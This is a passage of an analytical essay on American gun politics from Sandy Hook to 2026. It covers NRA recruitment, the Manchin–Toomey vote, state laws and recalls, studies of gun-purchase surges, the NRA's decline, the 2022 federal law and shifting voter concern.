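Other causes recruit similarly. Matthew Baggetta, who studies voluntary associations, told The Trace that perceived threats cause many of the swings in membership. He found that environmental groups lost members under President Clinton and gained them back under George W. Bush. The Sierra Club had 800,000 to 900,000 steady supporters in that period, and about 100,000 more came and went from year to year.

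The final step is to ask members to contact legislators just before a vote. In 1934 the NRA relied partly on rifle associations to relay these requests, but by 2013 it could reach millions of people directly. It also had far more money for lobbying than in 1934, most of it from dues and other member payments.

### Free sign-ups and the mothers' movement

The gun-control coalition grew quickly too. Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group backed by New York mayor Michael Bloomberg, gained 450,000 supporters for its Demand A Plan campaign in the month after Sandy Hook. More than 900,000 people signed a Demand A Plan petition, according to The Nation, and calls and emails overwhelmed the Brady Campaign.

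Signing up for Demand A Plan was free. Its director, Mark Glaze, told Talking Points Memo that the website had brought in about $600,000 since the shooting, in donations averaging around $80. That is about 7,500 donations, or one for every 60 new supporters. If each of the 250,000 people the NRA said it had recruited in the same month had paid $25, the total would have been more than $6 million.

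A free sign-up gives a group an email address and a chance to ask for more. Someone who pays dues has already shown some commitment, and the money helps fund the staff and the next appeal. Some NRA memberships were also free, so the difference isn't absolute.

Moms Demand Action lasted longer than most of the online campaigns. Shannon Watts, a mother of five in Indiana, started it as a Facebook group the day after the Sandy Hook shooting, so it was only four months old in April 2013. Volunteers soon formed local chapters, and at the end of 2013 the group joined with Bloomberg's. This gave it professional staff and a wealthy donor, which the Million Mom March had lacked when its funding collapsed. Walker's finding that outside money matters suggests why Moms Demand Action lasted.

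### The Manchin–Toomey vote

The Senate voted on the background-check amendment on April 17, 2013. Its sponsors, Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey, had both been friendly to gun owners. They exempted in-person private sales outside gun shows and, to address fears of confiscation, included a ban on a federal gun registry.

That text did not support LaPierre's warning about registration, but 41 of the 45 Republicans voted no, according to ProPublica. Five Democrats also voted no, including Majority Leader Harry Reid, who supported the amendment. Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013) explains that he voted no so that he could bring it up again. Counting him as a supporter, senators favored the amendment 55 to 45.

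PBS NewsHour's *Senate Blocks Expanded Gun Sale Background Checks* (2013) emphasizes that Democrats from rural states helped defeat the amendment, despite personal pleas from Newtown families. But Republicans could have defeated it alone, because 41 votes were enough to block it. Even if all four Democrats who really opposed the amendment had switched sides, it would have had only 59 votes.

It is hard to judge how much the NRA's new members affected the result. Many of the Republicans who voted no would probably have done so anyway. In 1999, background checks at gun shows passed the Senate with 50 votes and Al Gore's tie-breaker. In 2013, 54 votes were not enough because 60 were needed, and that rule mattered more to the result than any loss of support in the Senate. A new assault-weapons ban, which threatened many more gun owners, got just 40 votes the same day.

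### New York, Connecticut and the sheriffs

Reformers did better in states where they did not need a supermajority. New York passed the SAFE Act on January 15, 2013, a month after the massacre. It widened the state's assault-weapons ban, expanded background checks and banned magazines holding more than seven rounds. In April, Connecticut added more than 100 guns to its assault-weapons ban, according to MPR News' *NRA official* (2013). It also required background checks for all gun sales. Some Republican legislators voted for the law, and gun owners later challenged it in court.

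Some county sheriffs resisted the new laws. In New York, Tim Howard of Erie County said his deputies would not enforce the SAFE Act. In Colorado, 55 of the 62 elected sheriffs joined a lawsuit against the state's new gun laws. One Colorado sheriff, John Cooke of Weld County, argued that he could not enforce a limit on new magazines because nobody could tell when an owner had bought one. State police could still enforce the laws, however. Connecticut had abolished the office of sheriff, so its law did not face this resistance.

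### The Colorado recalls

After Sandy Hook and the July 2012 shooting at a movie theater in Aurora, Democrats in the Colorado legislature passed gun laws without any Republican votes. The laws required background checks for private gun sales and limited new magazines to 15 rounds. Gun-rights activists then collected signatures to force the state's first recall elections for state legislators, in which voters decide whether to remove an official before the next regular election.

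On September 10, Colorado voters recalled two Democratic state senators, Senate president John Morse and Angela Giron of Pueblo. Morse lost by 343 votes, 9,094 to 8,751, according to Recall Elections Blog's *Two Colorado State Senators Bounced in Recall Vote* (2013). Giron lost by more than 4,000, and Republicans took both seats.

Money does not explain the recall results. Contributions to the two senators totaled about $3 million, far more than the activists behind the petitions had raised, according to The Columbian's *2 Colo. lawmakers ousted in gun control recalls*. The Week's *Colorado's recall vote* reports that the NRA spent at least $362,000 and Bloomberg $350,000. Some independent groups did not have to disclose their spending, so the full totals are unknown.

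Low turnout probably helped the recall side, whose supporters felt more strongly about the issue. After a court ruling, voters could not use their usual mail ballots, according to The Colorado Independent's *Dems can't recall a loss like this one*. Turnout in Giron's district was only 36%, and about 10,000 fewer people voted there than in her 2010 election. Colorado's voters had approved background checks at gun shows by a wide margin in 2000, when a presidential election brought far more of them to the polls.

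Gun-rights activists tried to recall two other Colorado legislators that summer, but neither effort reached the ballot, according to Media Matters' *What The Colorado Recall Doesn't Prove*. A new petition that autumn led one of the two, Senator Evie Hudak, to resign so that Democrats could choose her replacement and keep their majority. The gun laws stayed in force, and in November 2014 Democrats won back the seats that Morse and Giron had lost.

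## 2012 to 2026: gun purchases after mass shootings

While the NRA was signing up members after Sandy Hook, Americans were also buying guns much faster than usual. A purchase surge is the number of guns sold above the expected level in the weeks or months after an event. A surge may not prove that a shooting has strengthened the gun-rights coalition, though people often treat it as proof. That depends on who bought the guns, why they bought them, and whether owning them changed how they acted politically.

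### How researchers estimate gun sales

The United States has no national register of gun sales, so researchers usually count federal background checks instead. This count misses some guns because a buyer can take home several on a single check, and some guns change hands without one. *Handgun Acquisitions in California After Two Mass Shootings* (Studdert, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that up to 40% of guns change hands without a federal check, well above Spitzer's figure of about a quarter.

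The count also includes many checks unrelated to gun sales. Some states run them on people who want a permit to carry a concealed gun, and some routinely recheck existing owners. In June 2022, the national count was almost 500,000 lower than a year earlier, even though estimated gun sales had risen by about 8%. AmmoLand's *Gun Sales Surge in June of 2022* attributes most of the drop to Illinois, which had changed its permit system and ran over 400,000 fewer checks.

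The National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade association, therefore publishes an adjusted count that leaves out permit checks and other administrative uses, according to American Rifleman's *Summer '23 Firearm Sales Trend Decelerates*. Small Arms Analytics, a consulting firm run by the economist Jurgen Brauer, makes separate estimates. For March 2018, the FBI counted 2,767,699 checks, while Brauer's firm estimated that Americans bought 1,594,988 guns, according to the Washington Examiner's *March saw 4th highest FBI gun background check ever after Parkland shooting*.

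Researchers then have to work out how many guns people would have bought anyway. Sales peak every December, and the Sandy Hook massacre took place on December 14, so a simple comparison with November would exaggerate its effect. They usually fit a statistical model to the long-term trend and seasonal pattern of sales in several earlier years, and use it to predict sales after the shooting. The surge is actual sales minus predicted sales.

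### Three million extra guns after Sandy Hook

Americans bought about 3 million extra guns between December 2012 and April 2013, according to *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, a summary by the economists Levine and McKnight of their 2017 study in *Science*. It was by far the largest surge since the FBI's data began in 1998. Levine and McKnight also tracked Google searches for "buy gun" and "clean gun." Searches jumped the week legislators introduced gun bills and returned to normal after the Senate blocked the background-check amendment on April 17.

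Levine and McKnight mainly asked whether the extra guns caused fatal accidents. Wellesley College (2017) reports that accidental gun deaths in those five months were 27% higher than expected overall and 64% higher among children. That was about 60 extra deaths, 20 of them children. The total of 60 is consistent with the usual number of accidents. Gun accidents killed an average of 519 Americans a year from 2011 to 2015, or about 216 in five months, and 27% of 216 is 58.

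Sales and deaths could have risen together by coincidence, so Levine and McKnight compared states. If the guns caused the deaths, deaths should have risen most where sales rose most, and they did. Sales surged in New Hampshire and West Virginia, for example, but not in California or Maryland. Any other cause would have to have affected the same states in the same months and then disappeared when sales fell.

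NRA-ILA's *The Science of Selling Gun Control* (2017) objected to the study's methods, including its use of a five-month window within eight years of data. The window runs from the shooting to the Senate vote, when the surge ended, so it doesn't seem to have been chosen because deaths were high in it. A better reason for caution is that 60 deaths is little more than one per state, so a few accidents could change the comparison. Some of the deaths may also have involved older guns, since the searches for "clean gun" suggest that owners were taking out guns they already had.

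### California's handgun records

California also had a surge, at least in handgun purchases. The state requires nearly all gun transfers to go through a licensed dealer, and it keeps a permanent record of each one with a number identifying the buyer. Studdert and colleagues used these records to study handgun purchases after Sandy Hook, which they call Newtown, and after the San Bernardino attack of December 2, 2015, in which a married couple shot and killed 14 people. The table includes a comparison with sales in the year before each shooting.

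| Handguns in California, six weeks after the shooting | Newtown, 2012 | San Bernardino, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra handguns | 25,705 | 27,413 |
| Increase over the expected number | 53% | 41% |
| Extra handguns as a share of the previous year's total | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Increase among first-time buyers | 72% | 52% |
| Increase among repeat buyers | 35% | 29% |

Purchases returned to their expected level within seven or eight weeks. In total, the surge added only about as many handguns as Californians ordinarily bought in three or four weeks, though it looks enormous on a weekly chart. The two shootings were among the most heavily covered in American history, and Studdert and colleagues warn that the response was probably larger than usual.

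Levine and McKnight may have missed the California surge because they used federal background checks for all guns over five months. A rise in handgun purchases alone that lasted less than two months would be harder to see in those figures.

Some of the buying in California also began before the shooting. In *The impact of spikes in handgun acquisitions on firearm-related harms*, Laqueur, Kagawa and colleagues (2019) counted from President Obama's re-election on November 6, 2012, and found 36,142 extra handgun purchases over 11 weeks. The first five of those weeks came before Sandy Hook. Cities with larger surges had more gun injuries over the following year, about 290 extra across the state, with a plausible range of 0 to 616. The researchers found no increase in deaths, but had too little data to rule one out.

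### Fear of crime or fear of new laws

People might buy a gun after a mass shooting because they fear being attacked, or because they expect a new law to stop them from buying one later. If they fear being attacked, the buyers should mostly be people without guns, especially those who live near the shooting. If they expect a new law, existing owners should buy too, and sales should follow political news.

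California's records offer some evidence that both fear of violence and the prospect of new gun restrictions drive purchases. After the San Bernardino attack, handgun purchases rose 85% in and around the city but 35% elsewhere in the state. After Newtown, purchases in the same area had risen about as much as in the rest of California, so the difference probably reflects local fear. Studdert told CNN (2017) that the results support the idea that fear of violence is partly behind the surges. Purchases also surged in late 2014, when there was no comparable shooting but a state law restricting sales of certain handguns was about to take effect on January 1.

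The large increase among first-time buyers is hard to interpret. Someone who has been thinking about buying a first gun has more reason to hurry before a ban than someone who already owns several. "First-time" here also means only that the state had no record of the person acquiring a handgun since 1995, so some of these buyers may have already owned rifles, or handguns they had bought before then or in another state.

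Surveys have not settled the question. On June 12, 2016, a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, Florida, while three psychologists were running a survey about gun ownership. *The impact of the Orlando mass shooting on fear of victimization* (Stroebe, Leander and Kruglanski, 2017) compared the 787 men who had answered before the attack with 943 different men who answered in the ten days after it. The share of non-owners who planned to spend any money on guns in the next six months fell from 31% to 20%, while the share among owners was 82% before and 80% after. Neither group became significantly more likely to believe that the government wanted to take people's guns away.

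Gun sales nevertheless rose after Orlando, according to BuzzFeed News' *Under Trump, Gun Sales Did Not Spike After The Las Vegas Shooting*. Stroebe and colleagues suggest that the people who buy guns because of a shooting are an unusual minority, and sales figures are consistent with this. Even the 3 million extra guns sold after Sandy Hook amounted to only about one for every 80 American adults. At that rate, a sample of 943 people would include about a dozen surge buyers, too few to raise the average noticeably. The second group of non-owners was also slightly more liberal than the first, although the fall in their spending plans remained after the researchers adjusted for whether they had ever considered owning a gun.

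### News about gun laws

Maurizio Porfiri, an engineer at New York University, and his colleagues tried to infer buyers' motive from the order of events. They used transfer entropy, which measures how much one series of numbers helps to predict another. Suppose an analyst has to guess whether gun sales will rise or fall next month. If past sales are no help, the guess is a coin toss, which has one bit of uncertainty in information theory. If also knowing how many articles about gun control newspapers have just published makes the guess right 80% of the time, the uncertainty falls to about 0.72 bits. The transfer entropy from articles to sales is the difference, 0.28 bits.

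Transfer entropy is the amount by which the past of one series reduces uncertainty about the next value of another, beyond what the second series' own past already does. Researchers shuffle the data many times to see how often chance alone would produce a result as large. A result that passes this test shows that the articles contain information about later sales. It does not prove that reading them makes people buy guns, because a president's speech could lead to both the articles and the purchases.

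The group's first study of guns, in 2019, used national monthly figures from 1999 to 2017. Coverage of gun control helped predict background checks, but coverage of shootings did not, and neither did the shootings themselves. NYU Tandon's *Gun sales go up when gun control is in the news* describes it as the first study to confirm a link between news about gun policy and gun purchases.

*Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations* (Porfiri, Barak-Ventura and Ruiz Marín, 2020) repeated the analysis for 48 states. News coverage of gun control predicted purchases both in the seven states with strict laws and in the 41 with looser ones, though the evidence was stronger for the looser ones. Purchases in neighboring states also helped predict a state's own. A mass shooting within the state made no detectable difference. This does not necessarily contradict the San Bernardino result,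 because a few weeks of extra purchases around one city would be hard to see in monthly figures for all of California.

Monthly figures could also hide buyers who react within days. *How advocacy groups on Twitter and media coverage can drive US firearm acquisition* (Slote, Daley and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses daily figures from the start of 2012 to the start of 2020. It counts articles about gun laws, mass shootings and violent crime in ten newspapers, and Twitter posts containing the word "gun" from 11 groups that favor regulation and nine that oppose it, including the NRA. It concludes that posts from the groups that oppose regulation directly drive gun purchases.

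The evidence for this is weak. When the opponents posted more than usual, background checks rose slightly the next day, but the correlation was only 0.048 after accounting for the other factors. The posts could therefore explain only about 0.2% of the remaining day-to-day variation (0.048 squared). The correlation was also not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.092), and it appeared in only 16 of 30 reruns with different settings. The correlation between coverage of gun laws and the next day's checks was 0.084, and it appeared in all 30 reruns.

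The daily results for violent crime are no clearer. More crime coverage predicted more purchases after six days but fewer after seven. Purchases also predicted the next day's coverage of gun laws, which Slote and colleagues could not easily explain. Some of the links the method finds are probably not causal.

Across these studies, news about gun laws predicts national gun purchases more consistently than any other factor tested. But fear for personal safety can also produce a very large surge without any gun bill. Brookings' *Three million more guns* estimates that Americans bought almost 3 million extra guns from March to June 2020, first as the pandemic began and then during the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd.

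### Do surges still happen?

Most mass shootings have not led to a surge in gun purchases. *A Time-Series Analysis of Firearm Purchasing After Mass Shooting Events* (Liu and Wiebe, 2019) examined 124 shootings between November 1998 and April 2016 in which at least five people were killed or injured. Gun purchases rose after 26, fell after 22 and did not clearly change after the other 76. Shootings that generated at least 1,000 newspaper articles within a month had about five times the odds of an increase in handgun background checks, but only ten shootings received that much coverage, so the estimate is very imprecise.

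Some of the 26 increases are probably coincidences. The model connects a rise of more than 200,000 checks in February 2014 to a shooting at a tribal headquarters in the small town of Cedarville, California.

The next table covers five of the best-known shootings since 2012. The first, second and fourth sales estimates come from Brookings.

| Shooting | Prospect of new federal limits | Gun sales afterward |
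|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | Obama proposed limits and the Senate voted on them | 3 million extra |
| San Bernardino, December 2015 | Obama called for limits | 1.6 million extra |
| Las Vegas, October 2017 | Little, under President Trump | No surge |
| Parkland, February 2018 | Little, but students led large protests | 700,000 extra |
| Uvalde, May 2022 | President Biden supported limits and Congress passed a law | Perhaps 250,000 extra in June |

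Las Vegas is the best evidence that a shooting alone is not enough to make gun sales surge. It was the deadliest mass shooting in modern American history, yet sales did not surge. Buyers did rush to get bump stocks, which the gunman had used to make semiautomatic rifles fire almost like machine guns. With Trump in office, bump stocks were the one product that buyers had good reason to think they might lose. Liu and Wiebe note that the federal government banned them in December 2018.

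After a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, Studdert expected no surge in gun sales like those of the Obama years because, he said, there was "no serious discussion about gun control" (Salon, *The NRA made lots of money after the Parkland shooting*, 2018). The students' protests put gun control back in the news, and estimated sales in March were 11.4% higher than a year earlier. But the increase was smaller than the Obama-era surges, as he had predicted, and sales for the whole of 2018 fell to an estimated 13.8 million guns, the second yearly decline in a row (The Trace, 2019).

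Gun sales also rose only modestly after the Uvalde massacre, in which a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers, even though Biden wanted stricter laws and signed one in June. The Texas Tribune (2022) reported that Texans bought 150,464 guns that month, 17% more than in May but only 2% more than in the previous June. Brauer's firm estimated national sales in June at about 1.5 million (The Washington Times, 2022). Long gun sales were up 8.9% from a year earlier and handgun sales were up 5.2%.

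These annual comparisons understate the change, because sales had been falling. In May they were about 12% lower than a year earlier. If June had followed the same trend, Americans would have bought roughly 1.25 million guns, and the table's rough estimate of 250,000 extra guns is based on that figure. Some of May's sales came after the shooting, so May is an imperfect baseline.

Gun sales fell again after Trump returned to office. The NSSF's adjusted count of background checks was 1,004,986 in June 2025, down 5.1% from a year earlier, according to GunsAmerica's *Gun Background Checks Top 1 Million Again in June Despite Summer Slowdown*. In June 2026 the adjusted count rose 11.7% to 1,123,006, although the FBI's unadjusted count fell 1.2%, according to the trade publication SGB Media (2026).

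Virginians buying guns ahead of their state's new restrictions may explain some of the increase in June 2026, but probably not most of it. Virginia has about 2.6% of the American population, so if its residents buy guns at the national rate, they normally account for about 26,000 checks a month. To explain the whole increase of 118,000, Virginia's checks would have had to rise to more than five times that level.

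### From purchases to political strength

Gun purchases could strengthen the gun-rights coalition by creating new owners who then vote or join groups, bringing the industry more money to spend on politics, and increasing the number of people who would lose something under a ban.

There is good evidence that surges create some new owners. In California, first-time buyers bought 59% of the extra handguns sold after Newtown and 54% of those sold after San Bernardino. If the Newtown share applied to all 3 million extra guns sold nationally, and each new owner bought one, the surge would have created about 1.8 million gun owners. If a tenth of them had joined a gun-rights group or written to a legislator, the coalition would have gained 180,000 active supporters.

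But none of these studies followed the buyers to see whether they did. A person who buys a pistol in a panic and leaves it in a drawer may never develop the gun-owner identity that Lacombe and colleagues linked to political action. NRA membership did grow during the Sandy Hook surge, but the prospect of new gun laws could have caused both the purchases and the growth in membership. Searches for guns returned to normal as soon as the Senate bill failed, so many buyers may have lost interest in the issue as quickly.

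The remaining extra handguns in California, 41% after Newtown and 46% after San Bernardino, went to people who already had one, so those sales probably added few new voters. More sales also don't necessarily mean that a larger share of the public owns guns. The Tribune reported that the rate of gun ownership in Texas had been declining for years because the population was growing faster than gun purchases.

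Surges in gun purchases bring in money for gun companies. Smith & Wesson raised its revenue forecast after the surge of December 2015, according to Fortune (2016). Investors have come to expect surges after mass shootings. Shares in Smith & Wesson's parent company rose 5.6% the day after the Parkland shooting. Fortune (2018) noted that gun stocks had also risen after the Las Vegas shooting, although no surge in purchases followed it.

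It is less clear how much of this money reaches politics. The free NRA memberships that gun companies offered in 2008 could turn sales directly into members, but the companies did not need a mass shooting to offer them. The NRA can also raise money without a surge in gun sales. Salon reported that the NRA's income rose after Parkland while gun sales still appeared flat.

Repeat buyers matter most for the third possibility, because someone who adds an AR-15 to a collection of hunting rifles now has a reason to oppose an assault-weapons ban. Bans often let owners keep the guns they already have, as those of 1989 and 1994 did, so it makes sense to buy before a proposed ban takes effect. Downloading an AI model would make sense for the same reason if the government were about to prohibit new copies. If a ban instead requires owners to surrender their guns, each additional gun makes the ban more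 expensive and may create another opponent.

Bans in other countries give this mixed support. Britain's handgun ban affected few owners and has lasted, but Australia's ban took guns from many more owners and has also lasted.

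## 2018 to 2026: Parkland, Uvalde and the weakening of the NRA

On February 14, 2018, a 19-year-old former student killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, with a rifle he had bought legally at 18. Florida's Republican legislature passed new limits on gun sales within a month. Over the next few years, the NRA lost more than a million members, and Congress passed a gun law the group opposed. Yet more than a dozen states made it easier to carry a gun, and gun owners won some of their most important court cases.

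### Florida's two laws

Six days after the Parkland shooting, the Florida House voted 71 to 36 against debating an assault-weapons ban. But on March 9 Governor Rick Scott signed a narrower law. It raised the minimum age for buying any gun to 21, extended a three-day waiting period to rifles and shotguns, and banned bump stocks. It also included a red-flag provision, which lets police ask a court to temporarily take guns from someone it judges dangerous.

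The same law let school districts arm some of their employees, though not most classroom teachers. That provision made the bill easier for many Republicans to support, but led many Democrats who wanted the new limits to vote against it. The bill passed the House 67 to 50 and the Senate 20 to 18. A state commission that investigated the shooting then recommended arming teachers as well, and in May 2019 Florida let classroom teachers carry guns in districts that chose to allow it.

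The NRA sued over the age limit on the day Scott signed the law. It had little hope of punishing him at the polls, because he was running for the US Senate against a Democrat who wanted much stricter gun laws. Scott won by about 10,000 votes. Gun owners in Australia had the same problem in 1996, when both major parties supported the ban.

The age limit is still in force. The Florida House voted in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to lower the age for buying rifles back to 18, but the Senate never took up the bills. A federal appeals court upheld the limit in 2025. On June 30, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the NRA's appeal, along with four other cases about gun restrictions on people aged 18 to 20, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* (2026).

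### Students march and gun groups recruit

Survivors of the Parkland shooting organized the March for Our Lives, which brought hundreds of thousands of people to Washington on March 24, 2018. Delta, United, Hertz and other companies ended their discounts for NRA members. Five states had red-flag laws before the shooting, and 13 had them by the end of the year. Republican governors signed five of the eight new laws.

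Gun-rights groups were recruiting at the same time. TheBlaze's *Membership, interest in gun rights groups soar*, citing *Time*, reports that Georgia Gun Owners gained 1,000 members in two weeks, on top of about 13,000. The Connecticut Citizens Defense League received nearly 200 applications in a week, up from the usual 15 to 20. Cleta Mitchell, a former NRA board member, predicted that not a single member would leave the NRA over the lost discounts, since nobody joined "for a discount on a rental car."

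The groups reported these numbers themselves. The Connecticut group's applications rose about tenfold, but 200 people were less than 1% of its 29,000 members. The National Association for Gun Rights said it might have grown by more than 30% in a week, which would have meant roughly a million new people. It claimed over 4 million "members and supporters," a count that can include people who have paid nothing.

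The NRA's tax returns are better evidence. Its income from dues fell to about $128 million in 2017, the first year of Donald Trump's presidency, and recovered to about $170 million in 2018. This fits the earlier pattern in which members joined or renewed when they expected new gun laws. Parkland therefore seems to have strengthened the NRA at first, even though it led to more laws tightening gun control than most shootings had.

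The students' organization lasted longer than the Million Mom March, but it also ran short of money and laid off most of its staff in early 2025.

### The NRA's decline

The NRA's worst losses began with an internal fight. In April 2019 its president, Oliver North, left after accusing Wayne LaPierre of financial misconduct. Reports followed about private flights, expensive suits and payments to favored contractors. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the NRA.

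James relied on New York's nonprofit law, which the rebels of 1977 had used to take control of the NRA. The NRA tried to escape by filing for bankruptcy in Texas in January 2021 and announcing that it would move there. A judge dismissed the bankruptcy case that May, finding that the NRA had not filed in good faith.

In 2022 a New York judge ruled out dissolving the NRA, but the rest of the case went to trial in January 2024, just after LaPierre announced his resignation. In February the jury found that he had caused the NRA $5.4 million in losses, of which he had repaid about $1 million. It also found that the NRA had mismanaged its charitable assets and failed to protect whistleblowers. In July the judge barred LaPierre from paid work for the NRA for ten years but declined to appoint an outside monitor.

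By then the NRA had shrunk. Its membership fell from 5.5 million in 2018 to 4.3 million, according to *The Reload*, a press release from the gun-control group Giffords that cites internal NRA figures obtained by the news site of the same name. Between 2021 and 2022, the NRA's revenue fell by nearly $24 million, or 11%, while its legal expenses rose 47.4%. It also spent far less on elections than it had in 2016.

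The scandal probably explains most of this decline. Parkland is an unlikely cause, since membership peaked in the year of the shooting. The decline also didn't happen simply because gun owners had nothing to fear, since the NRA kept shrinking in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress. In the past, that would have brought it new members.

Giffords concluded more broadly that responsible gun owners "are no longer aligned with the NRA." The membership figures cannot show that. Someone who stopped paying dues because LaPierre had misspent them could still oppose every new gun law and join another gun-rights group.

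The NRA is smaller in 2026 but still active. Doug Hamlin, who had run its publications, replaced LaPierre. Its lawyers took the Florida case to the Supreme Court, and NRA-ILA still sends gun owners news of bills, polls and court cases.

### The federal law of 2022

The NRA was already weakened when Congress took up new gun laws in 2022. On May 14, an 18-year-old white supremacist killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Ten days later, another 18-year-old carried out the massacre in Uvalde, Texas. Both gunmen had bought their rifles legally.

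President Biden asked Congress for a new assault-weapons ban, or at least a minimum age of 21 for buying such guns. The House passed the age limit in June, but Democrats held 50 Senate seats, so they needed ten Republicans to end debate. Senators Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, led a small group that negotiated a bill enough Republicans would accept. The table compares what Biden or House Democrats wanted with the resulting law, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act.

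| Issue | What Biden or House Democrats sought | What the law did |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers aged 18 to 20 | A minimum age of 21 for semiautomatic rifles | A search of juvenile and mental health records, taking up to ten business days |
| Assault weapons and large magazines | Bans on both | Nothing |
| Private sales | Background checks on nearly all of them | A broader definition of who needs a dealer's license |
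| Red-flag laws | A national system | Money for states to run them or other crisis programs |
| Domestic violence | A gun ban for abusive dating partners | A ban after a misdemeanor conviction, usually for five years |
| Gun trafficking | Stronger federal penalties | New federal crimes for trafficking and for buying a gun on someone else's behalf |

The law also provided billions of dollars for mental health care and school safety. It did not ban any gun, and the new checks affected only buyers under 21. Cornyn showed his Republican colleagues a poll in which large majorities of gun owners supported the law's main provisions.

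The Senate passed the bill 65 to 33 on June 23, with 15 Republicans in favor. Only four had voted for the Manchin–Toomey amendment in 2013. The House approved it 234 to 193 the next day, with 14 Republicans in favor, and Biden signed it on June 25.

The law was a defeat for the NRA, which had opposed it. But most Republicans in both chambers voted no, and those who voted yes took some risk. Delegates at the Texas Republican convention booed Cornyn that month and passed a resolution rebuking him. Only two of the 15 Republican senators who voted yes, Lisa Murkowski and Todd Young, were up for re-election in November, and both won. Four others were retiring.

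It is hard to know whether a stronger NRA could have stopped the bill. The bill's contents probably mattered at least as much as the NRA's troubles, because the sponsors had removed almost everything that would have affected existing gun owners. Florida's Republicans had raised the purchase age to 21, but the U.S. Senate lacked the votes to do the same. A similar proposal in Texas passed a House committee in May 2023, after another mass shooting in the state, but never reached a floor vote.

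In April 2025 the Trump administration moved to end about $1 billion in school mental health grants that the 2022 law had funded, and a group of states sued.

### Gun rights without a strong NRA

State legislatures kept loosening gun laws throughout the NRA's decline. About a dozen states let most adults carry a concealed gun without a permit at the start of 2018, and 29 did by 2024. Texas joined them in 2021, two years after gunmen in El Paso and Odessa killed 30 people within a month. Florida followed in 2023 but kept its higher minimum age for buying guns.

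The main reason is that opposing gun control had become part of being a Republican politician. In 1994 the NRA had to defeat Democrats like Tom Foley who had once been its allies. By the 2020s few such Democrats remained, and a Republican legislator who supported gun control had to worry about the next primary whether or not the NRA got involved. Party activists could apply this pressure themselves, as Cornyn's reception in Texas shows.

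In July 2025 Congress loosened a law that the NRA had fought in 1934. Republicans used a budget bill to end the $200 tax on silencers and short-barreled rifles, starting in January 2026. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Democrats could not block this one. But the Senate's rules adviser stopped Republicans from ending federal registration of these items, because registration was not a budget matter.

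Rival groups also took over some of the NRA's work. Gun Owners of America and the National Association for Gun Rights had long attacked the NRA for compromising too much. The Second Amendment Foundation and the Firearms Policy Coalition concentrated on lawsuits. A gun owner who was disgusted with LaPierre could therefore leave the NRA and support another group that opposed gun control.

The gun industry's trade association, the NSSF, relies on companies rather than individual members for its dues, and it also runs the industry's main trade show. Walker thought this kind of outside money kept interest groups alive. By 2022 the NSSF was spending more on federal lobbying than the NRA.

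The companies and rival groups could not fully replace the NRA, because none of them had its network of clubs and instructors or its experience of mobilizing millions of voters. Their survival suggests that a coalition backed by an established party can manage without its biggest organization for several years. It is too early to know whether such a coalition could manage for decades, since many of the gun owners active today learned their politics from the NRA.

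### Minneapolis, Maine and Bend

Party division also determined the political response to recent shootings. On August 27, 2025, a shooter fired through the windows of Annunciation Catholic Church in Minneapolis during a school Mass, killing two children and wounding more than 20 other people. Governor Tim Walz, a Democrat, said he would call a special session of the legislature to consider gun laws. The state House was almost evenly divided, and Republicans preferred to spend money on school security and mental health. The two sides could not agree on terms, and Walz never called the session.

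In October 2023 a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, although his family and fellow Army reservists had warned that he was dangerous. Campaigners bypassed the legislature by collecting signatures to put a red-flag law on the ballot, and in November 2025 about 63% of voters approved it, against the advice of the state's Democratic governor. Voters in Colorado and Oregon, which also have many gun owners, had passed gun-control measures in 2000.

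Oregon already had strict gun laws when a 16-year-old killed three students and a teacher at Silver Rail Elementary School in Bend on October 15, 2026. *Oregon has some of the nation's strongest gun control laws* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that the shooting was the state's fourth mass shooting of the year and that some groups wanted further laws. Within hours, state, local and national leaders called for an end to gun violence (Vulcan, *Leaders Call for Action in Wake of Silver Rail Shooting*, 2026). But Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, thought it was too soon to debate gun laws (OPB, *Kotek says focus is on families after Bend school shooting*, 2026). Oregon's legislators split along party lines over what to do (The Daily Chronicle, *Democrats and Republicans share grief over Oregon school shooting*, 2026).

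Gun-rights advocates had their own proposals by the next morning. *SAF's Moros Offers Better Alternative to Gun Control Following Bend Shooting* (Knighton, 2026) quotes Kostas Moros of the Second Amendment Foundation, who credited an armed bystander with stopping the attack. Moros wanted to let people with carry permits, including teachers, bring guns onto school grounds. He conceded that an armed citizen would not always be nearby, and also recommended stronger locked doors and professional guards. Suzanna Hupp had made much the same argument after Killeen, but in Bend an armed bystander had intervened.

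Some people in Bend reacted by taking concealed-carry courses, while others had their guns destroyed, according to OPB's *Bend community takes different approaches to heal from Silver Rail Elementary School* (2026).

### What voters cared about in 2026

Support for stricter gun laws rose after the biggest shootings and then fell. Gallup measured it at 67% in March 2018, just after Parkland, and at 66% in June 2022, just after Uvalde. By the autumn of 2024 it was 56%.

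In 2026 far fewer people treated gun policy as urgent. *NRA-ILA Ponders Reason for Waning Gun Control Interest* (Knighton, 2026) quotes the NRA's lobbying arm on two polls. In seven consecutive monthly Gallup surveys, no more than 0.5% of Americans named guns as the country's most important problem. A Pew Research Center survey before the midterm elections found that the number of Democratic voters who considered gun policy very important to their vote had dropped 22% since 2022, while the number of Republican voters who did had hardly changed.

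NRA-ILA attributes this to falling crime and looser gun laws. But the comparison with 2022 exaggerates the trend, because Pew's earlier survey came months after Uvalde. Pew also published the new figures on October 8, a week before the Bend shooting. Even so, Democrats' concern seems to have risen after Uvalde and then faded, while Republicans' stayed about the same, which would have widened the intensity gap again.

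### From *Heller* to *Bruen*

A few gun owners and their lawyers can challenge a gun law in court without majority support, and a Supreme Court ruling in their favor binds every legislature in the country. For most of American history, gun owners could not use this route because federal courts had not recognized an individual right to own a gun.

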